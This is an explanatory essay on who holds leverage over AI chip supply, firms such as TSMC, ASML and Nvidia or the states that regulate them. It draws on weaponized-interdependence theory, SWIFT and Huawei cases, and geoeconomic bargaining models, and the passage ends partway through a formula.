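# Whether semiconductor chokepoints empower chip firms or the states that regulate them

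## Which firms and states control the supply of AI chips?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large, repetitive calculations that train and run AI models. Making one takes companies in several countries. Typically, an American company designs the chip with mostly American software, and a Taiwanese company fabricates it on Dutch machines. South Korean or American companies supply the memory that sits beside the chip, and a Taiwanese company assembles the server. At several of these stages, no more than three firms can do the work. Such a stage is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that buyers cannot soon replace them.

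The United States was already using chokepoints in the chip industry against China during Donald Trump's first presidency. In October 2022, it went further and issued sweeping export controls to keep leading-edge chips from China (Bradford, Li and Waxman, *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*). Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence predicts that chokepoints empower the states with legal authority over the firms that control them. But a firm that nobody can replace should also be able to bargain with governments, including its own. Whether firms or states gain power depends a good deal on how the supply chain is built.

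### From design to delivery

Engineers begin work on an AI chip with electronic design automation software, which they use to lay out and check billions of transistors. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) names three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and describes the field as overwhelmingly American. Siemens is German, but its chip-design business grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon firm it bought in 2017. A newcomer would probably need several years to catch up at the leading edge, because the software has to match the exact behaviour of each factory's process, and the established suppliers work on that with the factories long before production starts.

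Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs AI processors but owns no factory to make them. It is the largest of the five designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments. The others are Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, and together the five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the programming platform for its processors, which consists of a compiler, programming tools and a large library of ready-made routines for the operations that AI models use most. A customer that switches to another maker's chips can usually run the same model, because the common AI frameworks support several brands, but its engineers must retune any code they had tuned for Nvidia's hardware and find the new faults.

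The time it takes to replace a chip supplier depends on the buyer. Google began using its own accelerators, TPUs, in 2015 and wrote its own software for them. By the end of 2025 it held more AI computing capacity than any other company, which Epoch AI attributes to TPUs, and it planned to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. In China, Nvidia's market share fell below 60% as the government pushed data centres towards domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware, which puts those chips five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's. This suggests that buyers can switch to a worse supplier if their government insists.

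To make the chip, a factory uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The laser alone has more than 450,000 parts, Bradford and colleagues report, and some of the subsystems that ASML assembles into the machines are made in California and Connecticut.

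Pham and Scholten cite assessments that a working Chinese EUV machine will not appear before 2030, and making one reliable enough for factory use would take longer. In 2023, however, Huawei released a 7-nanometre chip (the figure names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip), which its Chinese manufacturer had made on older lithography machines by repeating the printing steps. This method costs more and wastes more chips. ASML therefore controls the practical way to make the most advanced chips in volume, but not chipmaking in general.

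The factory that makes an AI chip almost certainly belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Other estimates differ because they define the market differently. IDC (2026) expects TSMC's share for the year to be 44%, but its definition also includes companies that make their own non-memory chips. Bradford and colleagues repeat a 2022 estimate that TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips designed by American companies. That estimate is old, but it is the most relevant to AI accelerators. Google and Amazon also depend on TSMC for the chips they design. According to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*,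 only TSMC can manufacture cloud companies' chips at scale with the best yields, whether those companies design their own or buy from Nvidia or AMD.

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Wei was answering a question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans, and had reason to make the task sound hard. But TSMC faces the same delays, and it was telling its own customers that supply would stay very tight. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new generation of technology takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production. A newcomer should expect to take longer, since TSMC is the industry leader.

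After the processor is made, it must be joined to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, and IDC reports a target of 125,000 wafers a month for it. Buyers have somewhat more choice at this stage. An analyst on the April call said some AI customers were considering Intel's competing method, EMIB, and Wei accepted that competitors had attractive technology.

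AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Three companies share the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18% in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. A supplier's share can therefore change a great deal within a year, but the same three companies still share the market. China's CXMT had 10% of the market for DRAM, the type of memory used in the stacks, but Counterpoint lists no HBM share for it. Most of the major new memory factories will not start production until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's later figures.

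The last step is assembling the servers. Hon Hai, the Taiwanese manufacturer also called Foxconn, does this for Nvidia's GB300 systems. Even this work has difficulties. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) appeared in October alongside a headline about Nvidia and Hon Hai using robots to improve assembly success rates. But Quanta and Wistron, also Taiwanese, do similar work, and Nvidia could probably move an order between them in months.

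The table compares the stages. The foundry shares are from TrendForce and the HBM shares from Counterpoint Research, both for the second quarter of 2026. The times for design software and server assembly are rough judgements.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home state | Time to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | Probably several years |
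| Accelerator design and software | Nvidia; also Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | United States; China for Huawei | Google has its own chips; Chinese designs trail by five to ten years |
| EUV lithography | ASML (sole supplier) | Netherlands | 2030 at the earliest for a Chinese machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | Three to five years for a factory; five to seven for a new process |
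| Packaging | TSMC; Intel as an alternative | Taiwan, United States | Shorter for designs that suit Intel's method |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States | About a year to shift between the three; 2028 for most new factories |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan | Probably months |

### Why the positions are hard to copy

Cost is the obvious barrier to competing with TSMC, which planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. Samsung's foundry business, its nearest competitor, took in $3.26 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, TSMC's budget for the year was more than four times Samsung's annual foundry sales. A foundry of that size could not match TSMC's spending from its own income.

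Money is not the only factor, because Samsung's share of the foundry market has kept falling even though the company has plenty of money and advanced technology. An analyst pointed out on the July call that Samsung was making huge profits from memory and could spend them on its foundry. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, about two quarters before TSMC's first was expected. But these were Intel's own laptop processor and Samsung's own phone processor. Outside customers need to know that a foundry will make their designs in volume, on time and with few faulty chips.

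That ability is largely tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The yield of a production line (the proportion of its chips that work) depends on a very large number of small adjustments that engineers discover by running wafers. The company that runs the most wafers learns fastest, which brings it more customers and more wafers. TSMC's conduct is good evidence that this knowledge is hard to transfer. It starts each new generation in Taiwan because, Wei said in April, production needs tight integration with research and development. It also expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. If TSMC cannot reproduce its Taiwanese factories abroad at the same cost, even with its own staff and recipes, an outsider will find it harder to reproduce them.

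ASML's case is a little different, since much of what a competitor would have to copy lies outside the company. The lasers come from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German firms that have spent decades fitting their work to ASML's machines. A Chinese competitor must build up equivalents of these suppliers as well as the machine, and Pham and Scholten doubt that a state can achieve this by decree, however much it spends. Specialised suppliers also make the chokepoints depend on one another, since TSMC's most advanced lines need ASML's machines, which in turn need Zeiss's mirrors.

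Habit makes it hard to switch away from CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Programmers learned on Nvidia's tools, employers hire people who know them, and new research code tends to appear for Nvidia's chips first. Switching is difficult for a university or a small company, but much easier for a company of Google's size, which can pay its own engineers to write an alternative. Nvidia's position therefore looks less secure than TSMC's or ASML's.

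### Profit and leverage

Leverage is the ability to get concessions by threatening to withhold something. A company may make large profits without it, so profits alone don't show that a company is powerful.

Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker, has profited from the memory shortage without gaining much leverage over governments. According to Counterpoint Research, it had about 2% of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 1% a year before. The whole market grew by 385% over that year, so Nanya's sales must have grown to roughly five times their former level or more. The market kept growing in the third quarter, to nearly $200 billion according to 凤凰网, with almost all of the growth coming from higher prices and only about a 4% rise in the quantity shipped. A 2% share would be worth about $4 billion that quarter, and much of the increase would be profit, since higher prices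 add little to a factory's costs. But if Nanya refused to supply a customer until that customer's government changed a law, the customer would have to bid for a slightly larger part of the other 98%. That would be expensive in a shortage, but not nearly expensive enough to make the government change the law.

Pham and Scholten argue that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is more exposed than one exporting $1 billion of lithography optics that nobody else can make. A company's prices are also a poor measure of what it could charge. TSMC had a far stronger position than the memory makers, but while their revenue was multiplying, it raised its wafer prices by somewhat over 5%, according to IDC. It may have wanted to protect long relationships with customers, or to avoid giving them a reason to pay for a second foundry.

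### Four tests of who holds the power

At least four parties may have power over the sale of an AI accelerator: the firm that sells it, the state where that firm has its headquarters, a foreign state with legal reach, and the buyer's state. A foreign state has legal reach when it claims authority over a product because, for instance, some of the technology in it came from that country. The United States can make such a claim over ASML machines that contain American subsystems. The buyer's state can block a sale as effectively as the seller's state by forbidding the purchase.

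Often more than one party can stop a sale of AI chips. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia ship its H200 accelerator to China, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies did not have permission to order it until several months later, and then only for particular institutions and uses. The sale therefore required more than an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship a controlled item. Nvidia could also have refused to sell, but that veto gave it less bargaining power because using it would have lost the company money.

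The terms of supply include the price, the quantity, the delivery date and any conditions on use. When supply is short, the most valuable term may be a place in the queue. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors in April that the company does not "play favorites among our customers", but with its advanced lines fully booked it still has to decide whose wafers to run first. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that by October people in the supply chain heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. The large buyers also have some bargaining power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, so a supplier has reason to avoid losing any of them.

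Company accounts show most of where the money from chips goes. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC kept 58.7% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Governments can also take a share, through ordinary taxes or direct charges on sales. Pham and Scholten note that the Trump administration put surcharges on chip sales to China that it might otherwise have blocked.

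*Who can change the rule?* A company may persuade a government to loosen a restriction, which is valuable influence, but the government can tighten it again without the company's consent. Whoever can rewrite the rule can in principle change the answers to the other three questions. In practice, a government may hesitate to use that authority because the firm is a large employer, an ally objects, or the buyer's state can retaliate.

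## What does the theory of weaponized interdependence say about firms?

If power belongs to whoever can change the rules, governments should have more of it than the firms they regulate. The theory of weaponized interdependence, which Farrell and Newman published in 2019, gives a fuller reason to expect this. Their main cases are international banking and the internet, and they mention chips only briefly. Firms matter a great deal at the start of their argument because they build the networks, but by the end they are mostly something that states use.

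### How firms build hubs and states use them

Farrell and Newman expected economic networks to become more lopsided as they grew. They were arguing against a liberal view of world trade, in which globalization spreads power among many governments and companies, and a state that breaks a trade tie also hurts itself because trading countries depend on one another. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed much of this thinking, expected the remaining imbalances to shrink with time.

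A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A few nodes, called hubs, usually have far more ties than the rest, partly because newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many. Some services also become more useful to each customer as more people join, and organisations at the centre of a network get more information, which attracts further partners. Eventually, a rival needs both a better product and a way to persuade many users to move at once. This is partly why Facebook kept its users even when competitors offered more privacy.

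Companies do all this to save money or to dominate a market, but they unintentionally create a tool of foreign policy for a government with authority over the hub. That government can learn about other countries from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch all the others. It can also cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. This can do more harm than an ordinary trade ban because the adversary loses its connection to everybody else who uses the hub, not just to one trading partner it could try to replace.

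The political scientist Drezner adds in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that private ownership may help a hub grow. States are wary of joining a network that a foreign government runs, such as Russia's gas pipelines. They worry less about one that companies run, so they may come to depend on it before any government thinks of exploiting it.

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a government to exploit a hub. It needs jurisdiction, either because the hub is on its territory or because its law reaches the organisation that runs the hub. It also needs suitable domestic institutions, meaning a law that permits it to use the hub this way and an agency that can enforce its orders. Strong opposition from domestic businesses, or a legal norm such as privacy, may prevent a government from using a hub it could otherwise control. Where several states have jurisdiction over the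 hubs, they may have to act together.

### The evidence from SWIFT and the internet

SWIFT is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

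In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, told the task force to ask the banks instead, and resisted government pressure for much of the decade. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury decided that it could lawfully subpoena the data. SWIFT found this especially hard to refuse because it kept a second copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist finance. Some European politicians objected when they learned of this, but the dominant group in EU politics quietly accepted it as long as the United States shared what it found.

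Governments used the chokepoint effect against Iran in 2012. A US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then barred SWIFT from serving them. SWIFT disconnected the banks, a step its chief executive called extraordinary. Iran made reconnection a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Governments therefore got the concession from Iran, while SWIFT lost some customers.

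Farrell and Newman suggest that the United States might have struggled to do this against united European opposition, since SWIFT is based in Europe. Events in 2018 make that less certain. The United States left the nuclear deal and threatened to reimpose the restrictions. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still disconnected important Iranian institutions, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. Apparently, the United States prevailed because it could do SWIFT more damage than the EU could, even though SWIFT had its headquarters in the EU.

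On the internet, the United States had jurisdiction over more of the hubs but used them mainly for surveillance. About 300 undersea cables carried 97% of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Northern Virginia. Under the PRISM programme, the US government could require technology companies to hand over foreigners' data. It also copied traffic from the networks of telecommunications companies such as AT&T. But it rarely told internet companies whom they could serve. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to weak institutions. Since the 1990s, American policy had left these companies largely to regulate themselves, so officials had few ways to order them to cut anyone off.

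Farrell and Newman also report that successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. A government that did not want to use a chokepoint had little reason to create the legal powers to do so, so the internet case does not show whether the government was unable or unwilling to use it. They call their two cases a plausibility probe, a check on whether a theory deserves more testing.

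Law may also help to create the hub in the first place. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that legal processes created the conditions for weaponizing SWIFT. Farrell and Newman describe what looks like an example. In 1997, the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network to more institutions. More of them joined and came to depend on it.

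### The same argument for chips

Farrell and Newman did not set out the case for AI chips as a list of premises, but their theory implies something like this:

1. Some stages of AI chipmaking are hubs that buyers cannot avoid for years.
2. One state, or a few states acting together, has jurisdiction over the firms at those stages.
3. That state has the laws and officials it needs to tell the firms whom they may supply.
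4. Authority over the firm is enough to control what the hub does.
5. The firms obey, and they do not get the orders changed.

Therefore, the state, rather than the firm, captures the leverage.

The hubs in chipmaking differ somewhat from SWIFT. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas Nvidia would want TSMC's factories even if no other company used them. Nvidia's CUDA software is closer to SWIFT, since programmers benefit when others use it too. TSMC's lead comes mainly from scale and experience. Farrell and Newman include both among the causes of concentration, so the theory can apply to a factory, but anyone using it that way has to check that customers cannot go elsewhere.

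*Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) describes how Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Exporters had to get a licence for each shipment, which could take up to 90 days. According to reports at the time, Japan produced about 70% of one chemical, hydrogen fluoride, and 90% of the other two. South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China, purified more at home and found a Belgian source for another of the chemicals. Its chip exports in 2021 were only 1.2% below their 2018 level.

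Some Japanese firms helped South Korea to do this by moving production there or to third countries, where Japan's restrictions did not stop them. Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that the firms, rather than Japan, had been central to the supply. A high national market share therefore does not prove that the state has a chokepoint, especially if its firms can take their knowledge elsewhere.

### Several states, one chip

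To cut off Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. The list names organisations that companies need a licence to supply with controlled American goods. But foundries in Taiwan and South Korea could still make Huawei's chips, so in 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or technology. A foundry that kept supplying Huawei now risked losing the American tools it needed for its other customers. Huawei's chairman put the cost at $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in smartphone sales to outside the top five.

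Beaumier and Cartwright call this cross-network weaponization, in which a state uses its control of one network to create a chokepoint in another. To find out where countries had such control, they divided the chip industry into design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. For goods, they added up the value of each country's exports, as a sign of how much others depended on it, and of its imports, as a sign of how much it depended on others. Designs hardly appear in trade statistics, so they counted how often patents from one country cited patents from another. The United States accounted for only 13% of trade in assembled chips in 2019, but in design its patents received almost three times as many citations as those of Japan, which came second.

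Patent citations are a rough guide to dependence, as Beaumier and Cartwright acknowledge, because a company can cite a patent without needing anything from its owner. The American share of the market for chip design software, over 95% by their source's estimate, is better evidence of dependence. Their country totals also do not separate ASML's power from that of the Netherlands. But the Huawei case shows that the state that uses a firm's position need not be its home state, since the United States decided whether TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, could supply Huawei.

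Other states can make similar claims. In October 2025, China announced rules claiming authority over foreign-made chips that use rare earth metals processed in China. Farrell argued that China was deliberately copying the American rule, and expected the bureaucracy behind the new controls to survive even if China withdrew them. One AI chip might then need permission from Washington because of the software and from Beijing because of the metals.

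A firm could gain by playing competing governments against each other if each had something to offer and neither could punish it severely. Farrell instead expects chipmakers to be caught between incompatible demands. When several states have jurisdiction over a chip, the home state may lose leverage without the firm gaining any.

### Officials and institutions

American officials have the legal means to give chip firms orders, and sometimes a threat is enough. In 2021, the Biden administration asked TSMC and other chip companies to share information on inventories, demand and deliveries "voluntarily". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said she would have no choice but to compel them if they did not comply. According to Farrell, the data would have revealed a good deal about the business of TSMC's customers. The request was an attempt to use the panopticon effect on a foreign manufacturer.

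Besides giving orders, a government's institutions have to work out which orders serve its purposes and who will be hurt by them. Farrell argued in 2025 that the Trump administration had weakened this ability. The National Security Council, which had coordinated policy under Joe Biden, had lost more than half its staff, and Trump was making decisions personally, including after a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang's lobbying persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

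Firms may achieve more when one person decides a policy, since they might need to persuade only that person. If the policy has to pass through several departments, they must persuade many officials, some of whom may have opposed them for years. The government's formal power is the same in both cases. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* discusses a more troubling possibility, that the administration makes deals largely to enrich its own insiders. If so, individuals would be using the state's authority to capture the leverage for themselves, but such motives are harder to prove than the deals.

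### What a government cannot order a factory to do

The Treasury needed only a subpoena to get what it wanted from SWIFT, because a copy of a record is as useful as the original. A government that took over a TSMC factory would get the building and the machines, but it would still need the engineers' tacit knowledge, the suppliers who maintain the equipment, and customers willing to hand over their designs. Laperche, in *Club Techno-Nationalism and Enterprise Knowledge Capital in the Semiconductor Industry*, therefore treats TSMC's knowledge as something that states and the firm develop and protect together.

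A government can stop a shipment without this knowledge, so the difference between SWIFT and a factory does little to weaken the chokepoint effect, at least at first. The difference matters more when a government wants the firm to do something, such as build a plant abroad or improve a difficult process. The firm can then comply slowly or send its second-best engineers, and officials may not be able to tell.

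Stopping shipments can also weaken the hub over time, since sales pay for research. Beaumier and Cartwright report that the Pentagon worried in 2020 that stricter sanctions on Huawei would reduce American companies' revenue and therefore their innovation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had told the Trump administration that the earlier controls might only hurt its members, because foreign rivals could keep selling. The association had an interest in saying so, but its argument has some force for a government that wants to keep its chokepoint.

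### Firms that delay, relocate and lobby

Much recent scholarship treats firms as political actors in their own right. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, uses the submarine cable industry to argue that relations between states and the owners of hubs are more contested than Farrell and Newman assumed. Woll, in *How governments are weaponising the private sector*, agrees that governments increasingly rely on companies, but stresses that governments can hold them to account through the law and financial penalties. The two views are compatible, since a company may be free to bargain over many things and still have to obey a direct order.

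Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024), in *A Chip War Made in Germany?*, examined how much freedom German firms had under American controls on China. Their survey of the supply chain identified 11 German firms at stages where China had little or no capacity. From these they chose Merck, Siemens and SÜSS MicroTec, which differed greatly in size and were publicly listed, so enough data was available. They used two commercial databases to trace the firms' facilities, suppliers and customers, along with annual reports and press coverage. They wanted to know how far each firm depended on the United States for operations, investment and technology, and whether the more dependent firms were more obedient.

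| Firm | What it supplies | Share of capital in the US | Share of sales from China | Response to US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Gases and materials for chipmaking | 64% of long-term assets | 13% | Invested in a new Chinese site and replaced many American components |
| Siemens | Chip design software | 43% of long-term assets | 12% | Kept two Chinese distributors until the US blacklisted them |
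| SÜSS MicroTec | Chipmaking tools | 15% of invested capital | About a third | Moved production from California to Taiwan and sought non-American suppliers |

All three depended on the United States and tried to keep selling to China within the letter of the law. Siemens is the clearest case of delay. In 2022, the press reported that two of its Chinese distributors had resold its engineering software to universities with military ties. Siemens replied that the software was not under sanctions and that it had not known of the ties. It dropped the distributors only after the United States put them on the Entity List in June 2023.

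Germann and colleagues point to the German car industry to explain why Merck or Siemens would take such trouble over roughly an eighth of its sales. All three firms supply Infineon, a German chipmaker that gets 51% of its revenue from its automotive business and 32% from China. China could retaliate against German carmakers, which have large investments there, if German chip firms seemed too eager to help the United States. South Korea sent a larger share of its chipmaking equipment exports to China than Germany did (51% against 26% in 2022), yet South Korean firms were reportedly reducing their Chinese investments before anyone ordered them to. Direct dependence on Chinese customers therefore does not explain why German and South Korean firms acted differently.

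The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A map of supply chains shows that the firms had a reason to think about carmakers, not that their managers did. Since all three firms behaved in much the same way, the study also cannot compare them with a German firm that had no links to the car industry. SÜSS MicroTec may simply have been protecting its own sales, a third of which were at stake, and few companies would happily give up even 12% or 13% of their sales.

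The study better supports the narrower conclusion that the firms had freedom only as long as enforcing the policy against them was not worth the trouble. They could choose where to build, which suppliers to use and how long to wait, and these choices made the controls less effective. But none of them openly defied an American order, and Germann and colleagues accept that the United States could force all three to comply if it was willing to extend its rules or reach an agreement with Germany.

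American firms can also influence a rule before it applies to them. According to Beaumier and Cartwright, years of lobbying by the American chip industry helped keep design software out of US sanctions. The Commerce Department did not extend its controls to this software until August 2022, and each additional year of sales was worth a lot of money to a software company.

A firm can also use a hub for its own ends. Drezner defines weaponized interdependence as something an "actor" does, without specifying a state, and notes that Amazon has learned to use its coercive powers over time. By that definition, a chip supplier might be weaponizing interdependence if it made customers accept its terms by threatening to cut them off. How much it could demand would depend on each side's bargaining position. Drezner warns, however, against stretching the concept to cover every kind of pressure.

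### How Farrell and Newman revised the theory

In a footnote to their 2019 article, Farrell and Newman wrote that companies might try to disentangle themselves from a network if state control came to harm them more than the network benefited them. In a 2021 book they edited with Drezner, they put more weight on how networks change. Once a state has used a chokepoint, companies and other states make decisions that alter the chokepoint's later value.

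Events since then are not an entirely independent test of the theory, because some of the officials who imposed the chip controls may have been acting on it. Farrell notes that Chris Miller's book *Chip War* quotes a senior official who suggested that weaponized interdependence had influenced thinking in the first Trump administration. The officials seem to have paid less attention to the theory's warning that targets would look for ways to retaliate.

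The theory has changed most on who can use these weapons. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China could benefit from them, and all their detailed examples concerned the United States and Europe. In their August 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, they described that June's "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing as a turning point and said the United States was now discovering what it was like to be a target. Two months after the essay, Farrell argued that China was better placed than the Trump administration to use economic coercion in its own long-term interest, though he expected China to make serious mistakes because it had little experience.

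The later work discusses companies more, but does not present them as much stronger. In April 2025, Farrell and Newman warned technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, that Silicon Valley had become entangled in geopolitics and had lost. Farrell's remarks on Huang's meeting with Trump suggest that a chief executive can sometimes change a government's mind, but not that Nvidia has escaped that government's jurisdiction.

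## When is a sole supplier powerful, and how much can a state take from it?

A buyer of AI chips will give up no more for a deal than it would lose by turning to its outside option, the best it can do if the deal fails. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) use this idea in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* to study how countries turn economic strength into influence over foreign governments and firms. They define power over a target as the difference between what the target gets if it keeps a relationship and what it gets if it loses it. For example, a threat to withhold ASML's EUV machines from China is strong only while China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

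### An example with one chip

Suppose a chip is worth 60 to a buyer, costs 10 to make and sells for 25. Buying it leaves the buyer with a net gain of 35. The buyer's best alternative, perhaps a slower domestic chip, would leave it with a net gain of 30, so access to the chip makes it only 5 better off. The seller gains 15, assuming it has no other customer for that chip, so together they gain 20.

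If the sale needs an export licence, 20 is also the most that the licensing state could take from the seller and buyer together. It could charge the seller 15 and demand a political concession that costs the buyer 5, or it could charge the seller the full 20, a heavier version of the levies on Nvidia's sales to China. With the full charge, the seller would have to raise its price to 30, the most the buyer would accept. A charge of 21 would require a price of 31, and the buyer would turn to the alternative.

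Now suppose there is no charge and the seller raises its price to 30 for its own profit. The buyer's gain is zero, so it loses nothing if the seller refuses to sell. The seller earns more than before, but neither it nor the licensing state can win a concession from the buyer by threatening to withhold the chip. The same is true of any monopolist that charges the most a buyer will pay, because the price already takes the buyer's whole gain. The seller could offer to cut its price back to 25 in return for a favour, but it would then be paying for the favour out of its profits.

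Few monopolists capture all of their customers' gains, because they usually charge many customers similar prices, which leaves part of the gain with those who value the product most. TSMC raised prices only modestly during the shortage, so its customers probably still had a good deal to lose if supplies stopped. A government may also lose more than the buyer does, for instance if its army or universities benefit from the chips.

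The buyer's state can make the buyer's alternative more attractive. Suppose subsidies for domestic chips and penalties for importing raise the alternative's value from 30 to 55. The foreign chip is worth only 50 more than it costs to make, so the joint gain from trading it is minus 5. No price suits both sides, so no sale takes place, and neither the seller nor the licensing state has any leverage. Subsidies are expensive for the government, but much of the money stays in the country. Compared with buying the foreign chip at 25, the country as a whole gives up only 5, while the seller loses 15. Compared with buying it at 30, the country gives up nothing.

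| Case | Buyer's gain from the sale | Seller's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 25 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Price of 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Price of 25, and another customer would pay the same | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Price of 25, alternative raised to 55 | −20 | 15 | −5 (no sale) |

The third case resembles a shortage, in which the seller can immediately find another customer. The seller then loses nothing if the state refuses a licence, so the state can extract only the buyer's 5 unless it can also block the other sale.

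A licensing state may also care about more than payment. If it believes the chip would do it 25 worth of harm in a rival's hands, it will not allow the sale for any payment up to 20. It then wants the ban for its own sake rather than as a threat. Clayton and colleagues draw this distinction for the sanctions on Russia, which might have served first to deter the invasion of Ukraine and then to weaken the Russian economy. A state that permanently refuses a sale benefits from the refusal but can no longer use that sale to bargain.

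### How a government combines its firms' threats

Suppliers can threaten to stop selling on their own, but *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a government can add to their power by coordinating them. In the model, firms buy inputs from suppliers in many countries, and courts enforce contracts poorly, so a buyer can take delivery and then refuse to pay for some of the order. The supplier's only real punishment is to stop dealing with that buyer, so it accepts an order only if the buyer would lose at least as much in future business as it would gain by cheating. One country, the hegemon, can get several suppliers to punish together. A buyer that cheats any of them then loses them all, which the paper calls a joint threat.

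For example, suppose that future dealings with a chip supplier and a software supplier are each worth 10 to a buyer, which could gain 14 by cheating the chip supplier and 2 by cheating the software supplier. Acting alone, the chip supplier would refuse the order, because the buyer would gain more by cheating than it would lose. If both suppliers would cut off a buyer that cheated either one, the buyer could gain 16 by cheating both but would lose 20, so both can safely sell to it. The buyer can now get a larger chip order than before, and the hegemon can demand something in return.

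The demand may be for money, a political favour or a change in what the buyer purchases from others. The hegemon makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer accepts if it is at least as well off as it would be without the arrangement. Clayton and colleagues also assume that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain, and that each buyer is too small to affect world prices. The most that the hegemon can demand is then:

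Micro-Power = V(joint threat) − V(separate threats)

V is the value of the buyer's present and future profits in each case. Micro-Power is therefore a cost to the target. The target's actions may be worth much more than that to the hegemon, and Clayton and colleagues call this value Macro-Power. When the United States pressed European firms to drop Huawei's network equipment, each firm considered only its own costs. But each firm that dropped the equipment made it less useful to the others, which made them easier to persuade.

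This is a gentler kind of power than an export ban, because the hegemon first makes the target better off. In the *Supplement to “A Framework for Geoeconomics”*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger also model the blunter threat to cut off any firm that refuses a demand. Repeating this threat partly undermines it, because a firm that expects further demands values the relationship less and so has less to lose by ending it.

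### Why substitutes matter so much

How much a cut-off hurts depends largely on what the target can use instead. For a small country that makes its final goods from many inputs, Clayton and colleagues calculate the loss from going without all the inputs that the hegemon controls:

Loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

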